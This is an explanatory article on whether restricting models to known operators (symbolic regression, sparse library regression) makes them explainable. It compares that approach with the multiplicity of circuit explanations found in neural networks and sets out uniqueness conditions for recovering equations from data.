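# Symbolic and sparse-operator models: does restricting what a model may compute make it explainable?

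## What does it mean to learn a model from a few known operators?

In machine learning, a program usually receives pairs of inputs and outputs and adjusts a model until its predictions come close to the outputs. Most current methods use a large, flexible model with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. A smaller family of methods lets the program build its model only from a short list of functions that someone chooses beforehand, such as addition, multiplication and sine. The functions on the list are the known operators, and the list is the operator set. Symbolic regression, the best-known of these methods, searches for a short formula that is built from an operator set and fits the data.

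Makke and Chawla (2022), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, explain the appeal of symbolic regression with a table of measurements of two electric charges q₁ and q₂, the distance r between them, and the force F. A linear model, F = θ₀ + θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂ + θ₃r, is easy to read, since the sign of θ₃ shows whether the force falls with distance, but it is the wrong law. A neural network will probably predict the force well, but it is hard to see from the network how force depends on charge. The ideal symbolic model is Coulomb's law, F = kq₁q₂/r², which has only the constant k to fit, but finding that formula is the hard part.

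### Formulas as trees

Programs usually store a formula as an expression tree. In such a tree, as *DIGEST* (2026) puts it, operators sit at the internal nodes and variables or constants at the leaves. With the operator set {+, −, ×, cos}, the formula x² − cos x looks like this:

```
        −
      /   \
     ×     cos
    / \     |
   x   x    x
```

The program evaluates the formula from the leaves upwards. It multiplies x by x, takes the cosine of x, and subtracts the cosine from the product.

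Complexity is the size of the formula, usually measured by its number of nodes, which is six here. This is the default in PySR, a widely used open-source program described in Cranmer (2023), *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*. The count depends on the operator set. If "square" were its own operator, the same formula would have five nodes. The count also doesn't reflect which functions the formula contains. *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression* (2021) compares e^sin(√x) with 7x² + 3x + 5. The first has four nodes and the second at least ten, yet most people would find the quadratic easier to understand. PySR therefore lets users set their own complexity values. Cranmer's example is the dilogarithm, which is common in particle physics but very rare in fluid dynamics.

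A longer formula can nearly always fit the data more closely, so the search has two goals that pull against each other. Suppose that five exact measurements come from y = x² − cos x, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and that a search has turned up these candidates:

| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 1 | 5.02 |
| x + 1.75 | 3 | 7.02 |
| x·x | 3 | 0.39 |
| x·x − 0.25 | 5 | 0.32 |
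| x·x − cos x | 6 | 0 |

The formula x + 1.75 drops out because x·x is the same size and has a far smaller error. The other four form the Pareto front, meaning that each is the most accurate formula found at its size or smaller.

A person can then choose a formula from the front, or the program can combine the two goals in one number. *DeepPySR* (2026) gives the usual form, error + β × complexity, where β is the penalty per node and a lower total is better. In the example above, any β greater than about 0.13 gives x·x a lower total than the formula that generated the data.

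### Free composition and weighted sums

Symbolic regression lets the program nest operators freely, so even a small set can produce many formulas. Makke and Chawla note that addition, subtraction and multiplication, together with the numbers 1 and −1, generate every polynomial in x with integer coefficients. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) defines the task as finding the tree with the lowest error among all trees up to some fixed depth, and the number of such trees grows exponentially with the depth. Cranmer points out that once a formula may contain arbitrary real numbers, there are uncountably many candidates. Most programs therefore improve a population of trees by evolution-like trial and error instead of trying every candidate.

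The other main form of the restriction gives up nesting. Its user fixes a library, that is, a list of finished candidate terms such as 1, x, x², sin x and cos x, and the model must be a weighted sum of them:

y = Θ(x)ξ

Here Θ(x) is a table with one row for each measurement and one column for each term, and ξ is the list of weights. For x² − cos x and the five terms just named, ξ is (0, 0, 1, 0, −1). Most entries of ξ should be zero, which is what "sparse" means here, and complexity is now the number of nonzero weights. Ordinary least-squares fitting tends to give every term some weight, so the methods add a penalty on large weights or repeatedly delete small ones and refit.

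Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, built their method SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) on this equation. In SINDy the output to predict is the rate at which a system changes. One of their test cases is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in a fluid:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − βz

A library of all terms up to second degree in x, y and z has ten entries, so the three equations have thirty possible weights. Only seven of them are nonzero. Brunton and colleagues argue that many physical systems are sparse in this way. They decide how many terms to keep by looking for the "elbow" of the Pareto front, the point after which further terms add little accuracy.

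A weighted sum is much easier to fit than a free formula, but it can never contain a term that nobody put in the library. Listing sin x, for example, does not let the model use sin(2.7x). Makke and Chawla generated data from sin(x²)·cos(x) − 1, with x between −1 and 1, and fitted it using a library of powers of x. The fit was nearly perfect (R² of 0.999, where 1 is exact), but the result was a polynomial that approximates the true function on that interval. A model can therefore predict well without recovering the formula that generated the data.

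### How an ordinary neural network differs

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. One common activation, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the error is small.

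Strictly speaking, a ReLU network is also built from a few known operators (multiplication, addition and one activation), but it uses many more of them. For the Coulomb data, a modest network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 4,481 adjustable numbers, while kq₁q₂/r² has one. The formula's operators also correspond to something in physics (a product of charges, an inverse square), whereas nobody chose ReLU for its physical meaning. Restricting the operators does little to make a model explainable without a limit on its size, because a formula of ten thousand nodes would be no easier to follow than the network.

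Other designs fall in between. Some networks use sines and products as activations, and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks learn a one-variable function on each connection and add the results at each node.

### When several models fit

When a search returns a formula with a small error, other formulas may do just as well. Breiman (2001) called this multiplicity of good models "Rashomon", after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters tell incompatible stories about the same crime. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a statistician therefore cannot tell, just from having found a good model, whether it is the one that generated the data.

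Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, make the idea exact. Choose a class of models, a data set, a measure of error L and a margin θ. If f̂ is the model in the class with the lowest error, the Rashomon set contains every model f in the class for which

L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ.

The set depends on the class as much as on the data. In the table above, a margin of 0.1 admits only the true formula. If we remove the cosine from the operator set and allow at most five nodes, the best available error rises to 0.32, and x·x, with an error of 0.39, falls within the margin. Restricting a class can remove good rivals, but it can also remove the right answer and leave several mediocre ones within the margin. With simple classes, researchers can sometimes list the whole set. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, cite methods that do this for sparse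 decision trees and scoring systems, whereas for neural networks researchers can only draw samples.

A model is identifiable when the evidence determines it uniquely within a stated class of models. The class is an essential part of the definition. In *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022) call an equation unique if no other function in the class V satisfies the same data. They distinguish parameter estimation, where the form of the equation is known and only its constants are missing, from symbolic recovery, where the form is unknown as well. A mature theory exists for when the constants are unique. Symbolic recovery leaves more room for ambiguity, and Scholl and colleagues found that almost nobody had examined this ambiguity.

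"Several models fit" can mean three quite different things, and they call for different remedies.

**Equivalent expressions** are different ways of writing the same function. Algebra shows that (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 agree for every x, so measurements cannot distinguish them and don't need to. But with only + and × available, the first form has seven nodes and the second nine, so the same function appears at two complexities and a search may waste time on both. PySR therefore simplifies its formulas occasionally, but not at every step, because a redundant form can lead to a useful one. Cranmer's example is x·x − x·x, which equals zero but is one small change away from x·x − x·y.

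**Rival functions** are different functions that fit the available data equally well. Suppose the only measurements are at x = −1, 0 and 1, and the outputs are −1, 0 and 1. Then y = x and y = x³ both fit exactly. So does y = x + t(x³ − x) for every number t, which gives infinitely many rivals among the cubic polynomials alone. Allowing only straight lines leaves one answer, y = x, but it is correct only if the true function is a straight line. Another measurement at x = 2 would be better evidence than this restriction, because y = x gives 2 there and y = x³ gives 8.

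The same thing happens with the Korteweg–De Vries equation, a nonlinear description of waves in shallow water, in an example Scholl and colleagues take from earlier work. One of its solutions is a single hump that travels at constant speed c without changing shape. That hump also satisfies the much simpler equation ∂u/∂t = −c ∂u/∂x, which holds for any shape moving at speed c. A program given only this wave cannot determine which equation to report, and cleaner data of the same wave would not help.

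A fit can also miss the right formula when library terms are nearly, but not exactly, interchangeable. Makke and Chawla fitted polynomials such as x⁴ + x³ + x² + x from twenty exact points between −1 and 1. With only powers of x in the library, they recovered the polynomial exactly. When they added sine, cosine, tangent, exponential and sigmoid, the fit missed the formula, and R² on new points fell to 0.886. They suggest that several of the terms have nearly the same shape over so short an interval. Twenty exact points are in principle enough to determine that many weights, so the larger library probably allowed close approximations to the polynomial rather than exact matches.

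**Rival mechanisms** are different internal computations proposed for the same input-output behaviour. The standard small case is XOR, the logical function that is 1 when exactly one of its inputs A and B is 1. One can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A":

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
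| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These formulas are equivalent, but they become competing explanations when someone claims that a particular device, such as a trained network, works in one of these ways. In the first account, some part of the device computes "A or B" as an intermediate step, while the second account involves different steps. When both inputs are 1, the intermediate values are 1 and 1 in the first account and 0 and 0 in the second. The final output is the same in both accounts for all four input combinations, so the evidence for choosing between them has to come from inside the device.

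In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call two explanations incompatible when they share a goal and a way of simplifying but describe different computations, or place the same computation in different parts of the network. Even for XOR, they counted 56 formulas that use only AND, OR and negation in trees at most three levels deep.

### A short history

Programs that look for laws in data date from the 1970s, when Patrick Langley's BACON rediscovered versions of Coulomb's law and Galileo's law of the pendulum from idealised measurements. In the early 1990s John Koza popularised genetic programming, which evolves expression trees by selecting them, mutating them and swapping their branches. *AutoSR* (2026) credits this work with setting the general pattern for the search. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University released Eureqa, which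 was convenient enough to bring symbolic regression to scientists with real, noisy data. Brunton and colleagues called Schmidt and Lipson's approach a breakthrough but considered it computationally demanding and hard to scale up. Their method, SINDy, published in a journal in 2016, replaced the open-ended search with sparse regression on a library. Work on both approaches continues. PySR came out in 2020, and *DIGEST* now tunes a large language model for symbolic regression.

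### Uniqueness, accuracy and readability

Whether the restriction makes a model explainable depends partly on when a limited operator set leaves only one possible function or mechanism, and on how many alternatives remain when it doesn't. It also depends on how much predictive accuracy, if any, a short formula loses compared with an unrestricted model. Breiman wrote of "the conflict between simplicity and accuracy", but the size of that loss has to be measured empirically.

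The third question is whether people can read the result. *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning* (2025) finds that researchers who search for equations often equate interpretability with sparsity. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, give this some support, reporting the view that a sparse linear model is comprehensible, while one with very many variables is no more comprehensible than a compact neural network. But *AutoSR* cautions that neither a low error nor a short expression establishes that a formula has the scientific meaning its users want. Counting nodes cannot replace testing how well people understand and use such models.

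## How many explanations does an unrestricted network allow?

Anyone explaining an ordinary neural network must first decide which differences between networks matter. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that many settings of the weights can implement the same function. In a ReLU network, much of this freedom comes from two simple symmetries.

### Different weights, same function

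The hidden units in a layer have no natural order. If we swap two of them along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same sums. A layer of 64 units has 64! possible orders, or about 10⁸⁹.

The other symmetry is rescaling. For any positive number c,

ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z).

We can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's output. Every ReLU network therefore belongs to an infinite family of networks with different weights and the same function.

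XOR again makes a convenient example. Each of these three networks has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and computes XOR when A and B are 0 or 1:

| Network | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(A + B) | ReLU(A + B − 1) | h₁ − 2h₂ |
| 2 | ReLU(3A + 3B − 3) | ReLU(2A + 2B) | ½h₂ − ⅔h₁ |
| 3 | ReLU(A − B) | ReLU(B − A) | h₁ + h₂ |

Network 2 is Network 1 with its hidden units swapped and rescaled, one by 3 and the other by 2. The two networks give the same output for all values of A and B, including fractions. Network 3 agrees with Network 1 on the four logical inputs, but when A and B are both ½, Network 1 gives 1 and Network 3 gives 0. Network 3's hidden units are also active in different situations from Network 1's. One responds to A without B, and the other to B without A.

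The symmetries do little harm to explanation. Any explanation of Network 1 also fits Network 2 once we relabel the units, although comparing their weights directly would be misleading. Networks 1 and 3, however, compute XOR by different mechanisms. We might expect to be able to tell which mechanism a particular trained network uses, because we can inspect all of its weights and internal values.

### Two ways to explain a trained network

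Méloux and colleagues tested that expectation in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. An explanation in this field consists of an algorithm and a claim about where in the network it runs. Researchers can start with either one.

Researchers who start with the location, an approach Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", look for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces the behaviour. Circuit error measures how much the circuit's outputs differ from the full network's, and a perfect circuit has an error of zero. The researchers then interpret the circuit. For XOR, they decide which activation values count as "true" and which as "false" at each unit, then name the logic gate the unit computes.

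In Network 1, the unit h₁ has the value 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count 1 and 2 as true, h₁ computes "A or B". If we count only 2 as true, it computes "A and B". The mapping from activations to logical values has to be consistent, meaning that each logical value, including the output, must follow from the ones before it. The first choice is consistent because the output is true when h₁ is true and h₂, which computes "A and B", is false. The second is not, because both units would be false for the inputs (0, 0) and also for (0, 1), and no logic gate can take the same values and output 0 in one case and 1 in the other.

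Even if we require consistency, we could let a high value of h₁ stand for false, so that the unit computes "neither A nor B", and change the output gate to compensate. We could do the same for h₂. If reversed codings count as separate readings, even this tiny network has four readings, and such choices multiply as the circuit grows.

The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts from a candidate algorithm and searches the network for places where the algorithm's intermediate steps might occur. Its test is more demanding because we intervene in the network. Suppose the algorithm is "A or B, but not both", with "A or B" located in h₁ and "A and B" in h₂. We run Network 1 on (0, 0) and on (1, 1), then repeat the first run with the value of h₁ copied from the second. In the algorithm, this swap makes "A or B" true while "A and B" stays false, so the answer should be 1. In the network, the output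 becomes 2 − 0 = 2, which is the right answer if we count everything above ½ as 1. Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree, is 100% here.

The test can also reject an algorithm. "A without B, or B without A" cannot be located in the hidden units of Network 1, because both units depend only on the sum A + B and so have the same values for (0, 1) as for (1, 0).

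### What the enumeration found

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on XOR and other Boolean functions. The networks were small enough for them to list and check every candidate explanation, so their counts don't depend on how well a search method worked.

XOR had 85 perfect circuits, each with an average of 535.8 consistent readings as logic gates. That makes about 45,500 explanations for a function with four possible inputs. Starting from the algorithm reduced the number, but even with only two candidate algorithms, 159 mappings into the network had perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Several algorithms could fit the same network, and a single algorithm could fit in several places.

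The problem was much worse in wider networks. As the hidden width grew from 2 to 5 units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the strategy that starts from the circuit, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from the algorithm.

Spare units can have this effect. If Network 1 has k identical copies of h₁, and its output is the sum of the copies minus 2k·h₂, it still computes XOR when we count everything above ½ as 1. So does any circuit made of h₂ and at least one of the copies. That gives 2ᵏ − 1 perfect circuits, which is one for a single copy and fifteen for four. Training will rarely produce exact copies, but units that do roughly the same job allow a similar choice of circuits.

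Méloux and colleagues still found multiple explanations when they changed the length of training, added noise, or trained one network on several tasks at once, which might be expected to leave less room for redundancy. They found the same kind of ambiguity in a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They caution, however, that all of these are toy models, and the counts are little guide to how many explanations a large network would have.

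### Restricting the explanation or restricting the learner

All of these explanations were already limited to known operators. The first strategy allowed only logic gates, and the second considered just two algorithms. This is a very small operator set by the standards of symbolic regression, and there was no noise or missing data, because XOR has only four inputs and the researchers used all of them. The restriction still did not produce a unique explanation, because it applied to the explanations and not to the network. Training could spread the computation over the units in any way that reduced the error, and the researchers then had to decide which units to include and which activation values to call true.

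Suppose instead that the learner can only build models from AND, OR and NOT. Every unit then outputs 0 or 1, and its gate is part of the model's definition, so nobody has to choose thresholds or guess gates. One can look up whether the model computes XOR as "A or B, but not both" or in another way. The model may still contain redundant gates, and hence several circuits that would each be enough to compute the output, but every step of its computation is already known.

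This kind of restriction therefore removes most of the doubt about what the model computes. The model may still be the wrong account of the data, because other functions can fit the same incomplete table of inputs. Whether the data allow only one function is a separate mathematical question, which theorems settle for some classes of models.

The difference matters when applying known operators to existing networks. Translating a trained network into formulas restricts only the explanation, as Méloux and colleagues did with logic gates.

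### Does a milder restriction on training help?

An option between these two extremes is to leave the operators unrestricted and only encourage the network to develop a simple structure. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up listed at ICLR 2026, examined this option by training small networks on Boolean tasks under different conditions and counting the equivalent circuits that emerged.

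Two of the methods it tested induce sparsity. L1 regularisation adds the absolute values of the weights to the error minimised in training, which pushes many weights towards zero. Orthogonalisation pushes the weight vectors of different units to be perpendicular, so the units are less likely to duplicate one another's work. Both methods correlated only weakly with uniqueness, whereas larger hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits, in line with the earlier result on width.

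Task complexity was also a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway, but the number of redundant circuits rose. This suggests that counting circuits can exaggerate how much they differ, since several may share the same essential pathway and differ only in unnecessary parts.

L1 regularisation has only a weak effect here, although similar penalties work well in sparse regression on a library, where each term has a fixed meaning. Once the penalty has removed every term except x² and cos x, we know what is left. In a network, the penalty leaves fewer units, but each can still compute whatever was useful in training. The result also comes from fairly weak regularisation of very small networks, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from much stronger limits, such as training language models with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero.

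### Do the toy results carry over to language models?

Nobody can list every circuit of a language model, but several groups have shown that more than one exists. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, worked mainly with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their main test was indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They treated the model as a graph whose edges connect its attention heads (which move information between words) and its MLP blocks (ordinary layers of neurons). They found one set of edges that could perform the task with all other edges set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those edges.

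Chen and colleagues obtained two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both got every example right. The circuits had only 96 edges in common, or 4.1% of all the edges that appear in either. They describe this overlap as close to chance, though by a simple count, picking the same numbers of edges at random would give about 46 in common, roughly half as many. On eight other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%.

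They attribute this partly to combinatorics. The edges' contributions are approximately additive, and the model's answer depends only on whether their total favours the right name by some margin. With more than 30,000 edges, there are so many possible subsets that some with few edges in common will produce nearly the same total.

One can object that the search was designed to find different circuits and adjusted its selection of edges until the task succeeded, so a circuit it found might do the task without being what GPT-2 normally relies on. Chen and colleagues reply that overlap is also low without the penalty. In twenty runs that differed only in their random starting points, 6,560 edges appeared in at least one circuit, and 20 were common to all the circuits.

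Some of their other results, however, suggest that the circuits share a core. With the penalty, the twenty circuits had only 11 edges in common, but those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and three of them achieved 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues prohibited those three edges, the search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task. It succeeded only after they divided the task into two sentence patterns, based on the order of the names, and searched for a separate circuit for each. They conclude that no component is indispensable. A more cautious reading is that most of the circuit is replaceable, but a few connections are hard to avoid in any circuit that handles both patterns.

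Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, came closer to the exhaustive approach by considering only 12 neurons at a time, which have 4,096 subsets. The models had to answer questions in two steps. For example, to reach the answer "Scar", a model first had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. When Yavuz copied in the values of 12 selected neurons from a run on the simpler question about the main character, the models usually ranked "Simba" above "Scar". Copying the values of 12 random neurons never changed the answer.

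In many cases, a few of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it strongly preferred it (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the line between slight and strong preference after seeing some of the results, and so calls this pattern exploratory. If it holds up, a single explanation may be more realistic for behaviour that a model is confident about.

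### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Two circuits with few edges in common might still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model is given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to produce D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialised, since those for rare words were larger and had different edges. But edges found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a core shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Exchanging internal values between groups also left the behaviour intact. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers applied it to small models trained to follow two different rules, and it distinguished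 them.

On this evidence, some of the apparent multiplicity comes from the extraction method, which has to select among redundant edges and can select different ones each time. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own circuits were not functionally interchangeable. So structurally different circuits may or may not be different mechanisms.

The answer also depends on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components with circuits made of single neurons. The large components recurred across examples of a task, but mostly because the same MLP blocks appeared in the circuits for every task. Neuron-level circuits differed between tasks but also between examples of the same task, so neither kind of circuit was both stable and specific to its task. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that even replacing examples with others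 that have the same meaning can change a circuit substantially.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the aim is to predict or control a network, but that the lack of one is a problem if interpretability is supposed to provide understanding. They add that in some sciences several valid theories coexist. The question is part of a wider disagreement between "pragmatic" researchers, who judge methods by practical results, and "ambitious" ones, who want a full account of how networks work. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of an ICML 2026 workshop around that debate (*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*).

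The pragmatic case is strong for prediction when the inputs resemble those already tested. All 85 perfect circuits for XOR give the same four answers, so any of them will do. The case is weaker for new kinds of input. Someone who knew only that a sealed device computes XOR could model it as Network 1 and expect an output of 1 when both inputs are ½, or model it as Network 3 and expect 0.

An engineer can produce a behaviour using any one of several sufficient sets of neurons, as in Yavuz's experiments, but removing it requires knowing all the routes that can produce it. When Chen and colleagues cut the three core edges in the full GPT-2 model one at a time, accuracy never fell below 99.8%, so disabling one part of a single correct explanation would have had almost no effect. When they cut any two together, accuracy dropped to about 31%.

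Researchers can also control a model's output while being wrong about how the model produces it. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons affected the output but held no detectable information about the particular city. Their values were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with values from questions about other capitals hardly changed the answer. Without this second test, the first result could be mistaken for evidence that the neurons store facts about capitals.

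Uniqueness matters most when someone uses an explanation as evidence of how a system makes decisions. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers explanations filed with a regulator. If reasonable choices of method lead to different circuits, a company could report whichever one looks best, and the regulator would not know that others existed. Similarly, a circuit that leaves out some feature of the input, such as a person's sex, is weak evidence that the model ignores that feature if another, equally accurate circuit includes it.

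Even here, an explanation need not be unique, as long as all valid explanations agree on the point at issue. Sun and Toneva (2026) take a related approach in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They ask when two models share an interpretation, rather than looking for the one correct interpretation of each. Stricter tests can also reduce the number of candidate explanations, although *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post on experiments with toy networks, reports that counterfactual tests ruled out some candidates but still left the edges undetermined.

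Researchers can list all the explanations of a network with only a few units and see what they have in common, but they can only sample the explanations of a language model, and one that nobody has found may disagree with the rest. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This is a sensible precaution, and the 11 edges shared by all twenty GPT-2 circuits show that it can isolate a small part of the network that produces most of the behavior.

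## When does a restricted model class leave only one answer?

Scholl and colleagues give an exact condition for uniqueness in model classes that are closed under addition and subtraction, meaning that the sum or difference of two models in the class also belongs to it. Polynomials form such a class, as do weighted sums of the terms in a library. If a model in the class fits the data exactly, it is the only one that does if and only if the zero function is the only one in the class that equals zero at every data point.

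If F and G both fit the data exactly, then F − G belongs to the class and vanishes on all the data. If only the zero function in the class does that, F and G are the same. Conversely, if some nonzero function H in the class vanishes on all the data, then F + H is a different model in the class that fits exactly as well as F.

In the earlier example with measurements at x = −1, 0 and 1, H is x³ − x. Adding multiples of H to y = x gives the rival cubics, and the measurement at x = 2 rules them out because H equals 6 there. The condition doesn't involve F, so researchers can check whether their data could single out a model before they have found one.

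### Larger classes need richer data

Scholl and colleagues apply the condition to laws of change. Let u(t, x) be, for example, the height of a wave at time t and position x. Subscripts stand for rates of change, so u_t is how fast the height changes over time, u_x is the slope of the wave, and u_xx is the rate at which the slope changes along the wave. The law to find has the form

u_t = F(g₁, …, g_k),

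where g₁ to g_k are the quantities F may use, such as u and u_x. Each time and position supplies one point in k-dimensional space, and F must give the right u_t at all of these points. For now, assume that we know u without error throughout some region of time and space.

A larger class of laws contains more functions that might vanish on the data, so the data must meet a stronger condition:

| Laws allowed | Condition on the data | Is the condition necessary? |
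|---|---|---|
| Linear | g₁, …, g_k are linearly independent | Yes |
| Polynomial | No nonzero polynomial in g₁, …, g_k vanishes on the data | Yes |
| Analytic | The Jacobian of g has rank k at some point | No, only sufficient |
| Continuous | The points come arbitrarily close to every point of k-dimensional space | Yes |

Restricting a model to linear laws leaves more than one answer when one of the quantities is a weighted sum of the others. For example, the function u = e^(x−3t) equals its own slope in x, u_x, so u_t = −3u_x and u_t = −3u are both correct.

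The function u = sin(x + t) fits only one linear law for u_t in terms of u and u_x, but it fits more than one polynomial law. Its slope, u_x = cos(x + t), is not a multiple of u, so u_t = u_x is the only linear law. However, sin² + cos² = 1, so u² + u_x² − 1 is zero everywhere. If we allow polynomials, u_t = u_x + u² + u_x² − 1 therefore fits just as well.

An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point. Polynomials, sine, cosine and the exponential are analytic, and so is anything made by adding, multiplying and nesting them. This includes every formula that symbolic regression can build from the operators {+, −, ×, sin, cos, exp}. Two analytic functions that agree throughout even a tiny region must agree everywhere, so if the data points fill some small region of the k-dimensional space, only one analytic function can match them.

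One way to check this is to compute the Jacobian, the table of rates at which g₁ to g_k change with t and x. If it has rank k at some point, small changes in t and x can move the data point in all k directions, so the points fill a region around it. For u = (x + bt)e^(at), with u and u_x as the two quantities, the determinant of the Jacobian is −a·e^(2at). If a ≠ 0, this is never zero, so u_t = au + bu_x is the only analytic law in u and u_x that fits.

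For a wave in one dimension of space, this test can't confirm that a law using three or more quantities is unique, because the only variables are t and x, so the rank can't exceed two. A rank below k does not prove that the law is ambiguous either. Allowing F to use another quantity can also make the law ambiguous. In the last example, u_xx is always zero, so if F may use u_xx, we can add any multiple of it to the law and it will still hold.

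Merely continuous laws are almost never unique. In the same example, the slope u_x = e^(at) is always positive, so max(0, −u_x) vanishes on all the data. The law

u_t = au + bu_x + max(0, −u_x)

fits perfectly, but it makes different predictions for any wave that slopes downwards. The extra term is ReLU(−u_x), which a single unit in a ReLU network can compute. One badly chosen operator can introduce the same problem into symbolic regression. A square root lets a search build √(x²), which is the absolute value of x, and no measurements at positive x can distinguish that from x.

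These results assume that we know u throughout a region, but a real data set has a finite number of points. With measurements at x₁, …, x_n, the product (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − x_n) is zero at every measured point and uses only subtraction and multiplication. Adding it to any formula that fits the data gives a different formula that fits equally well. A finite data set can therefore single out one formula only if we also limit how long formulas may be.

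### One wave or two

The Korteweg–De Vries equation shows how to use a vanishing function to choose the next experiment. Its standard form is

u_t + 6uu_x + u_xxx = 0,

and one of its solutions is the single hump, or soliton,

u = (c/2) sech²(½√c · (x − ct − a)).

Here sech is a bell-shaped function, a is the starting position, and the hump has height c/2 and speed c. (Scholl and colleagues print the term 6uu_x with the opposite sign, which would turn the hump into a trough.)

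As we saw earlier, the hump also satisfies u_t = −c·u_x. Subtracting one law from the other gives a function that vanishes everywhere on the hump:

H = c·u_x − 6uu_x − u_xxx.

Suppose that the library contains u_x, uu_x and u_xxx, so that every candidate law has the form

u_t = αu_x + βuu_x + γu_xxx.

Because H vanishes, we can replace u_xxx with c·u_x − 6uu_x. The law then fits the hump exactly if

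α = −c(1 + γ) and β = 6γ.

We can choose γ freely, so infinitely many laws fit. Setting γ = 0 gives u_t = −c·u_x, and γ = −1 gives the Korteweg–de Vries equation.

Adding a second hump with a different height, and hence a different speed c′, means the weights must also satisfy α = −c′(1 + γ). Both equations for α can hold only if γ = −1, which gives α = 0 and β = −6. The Korteweg–De Vries equation is therefore the only one in this library that fits both humps. The equation u_t = −c·u_x fails because it moves every wave at the same speed, whereas humps of height ½ and 2 travel at speeds 1 and 4.

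This experiment follows from the form of H, which contains c and so is nonzero for a hump with a different speed. Scholl and colleagues note that the researchers who described this ambiguity in 2017 could resolve it only because they already knew which equation they wanted. Looking for vanishing functions doesn't require that knowledge. In Scholl and colleagues' numerical tests on 60,000 points from a single hump, u_t = −c·u_x was the only linear law in u, u_x, u_xx and u_xxx, but it was no longer unique once they also allowed squares and products of these quantities.

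Two heights are enough only for the three-term library. The function

uu_xxx − u_xu_xx + 3u²u_x

vanishes on a single hump of any height. If its three terms were in the library too, recordings of single humps could never settle the matter, however many we made. We would need a wave of another shape, such as two humps colliding.

### What sparsity adds

A limit on the number of terms works differently, because models with at most k terms are not closed under subtraction. For example, x + x² and x³ + x⁴ have two terms each, but their difference has four. Scholl and colleagues leave limits on complexity to future work, but an older answer for models built from a library relies on the same subtraction.

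In the form y = Θξ, Θ has one column for each term. If two different models with at most k terms each, ξ and ξ′, fit the same data, then Θ(ξ − ξ′) = 0, and ξ − ξ′ has at most 2k nonzero weights. The library therefore contains a linearly dependent set of at most 2k columns. Conversely, if such a set exists, some weighted sum of its columns is zero, and moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two models with at most k terms each that agree on all the data.

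Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, studied the sparsest way to write a signal as a weighted sum of given columns. The size of the smallest linearly dependent set of columns is now called the spark. Every k-term model is unique among k-term models exactly when

spark(Θ) > 2k.

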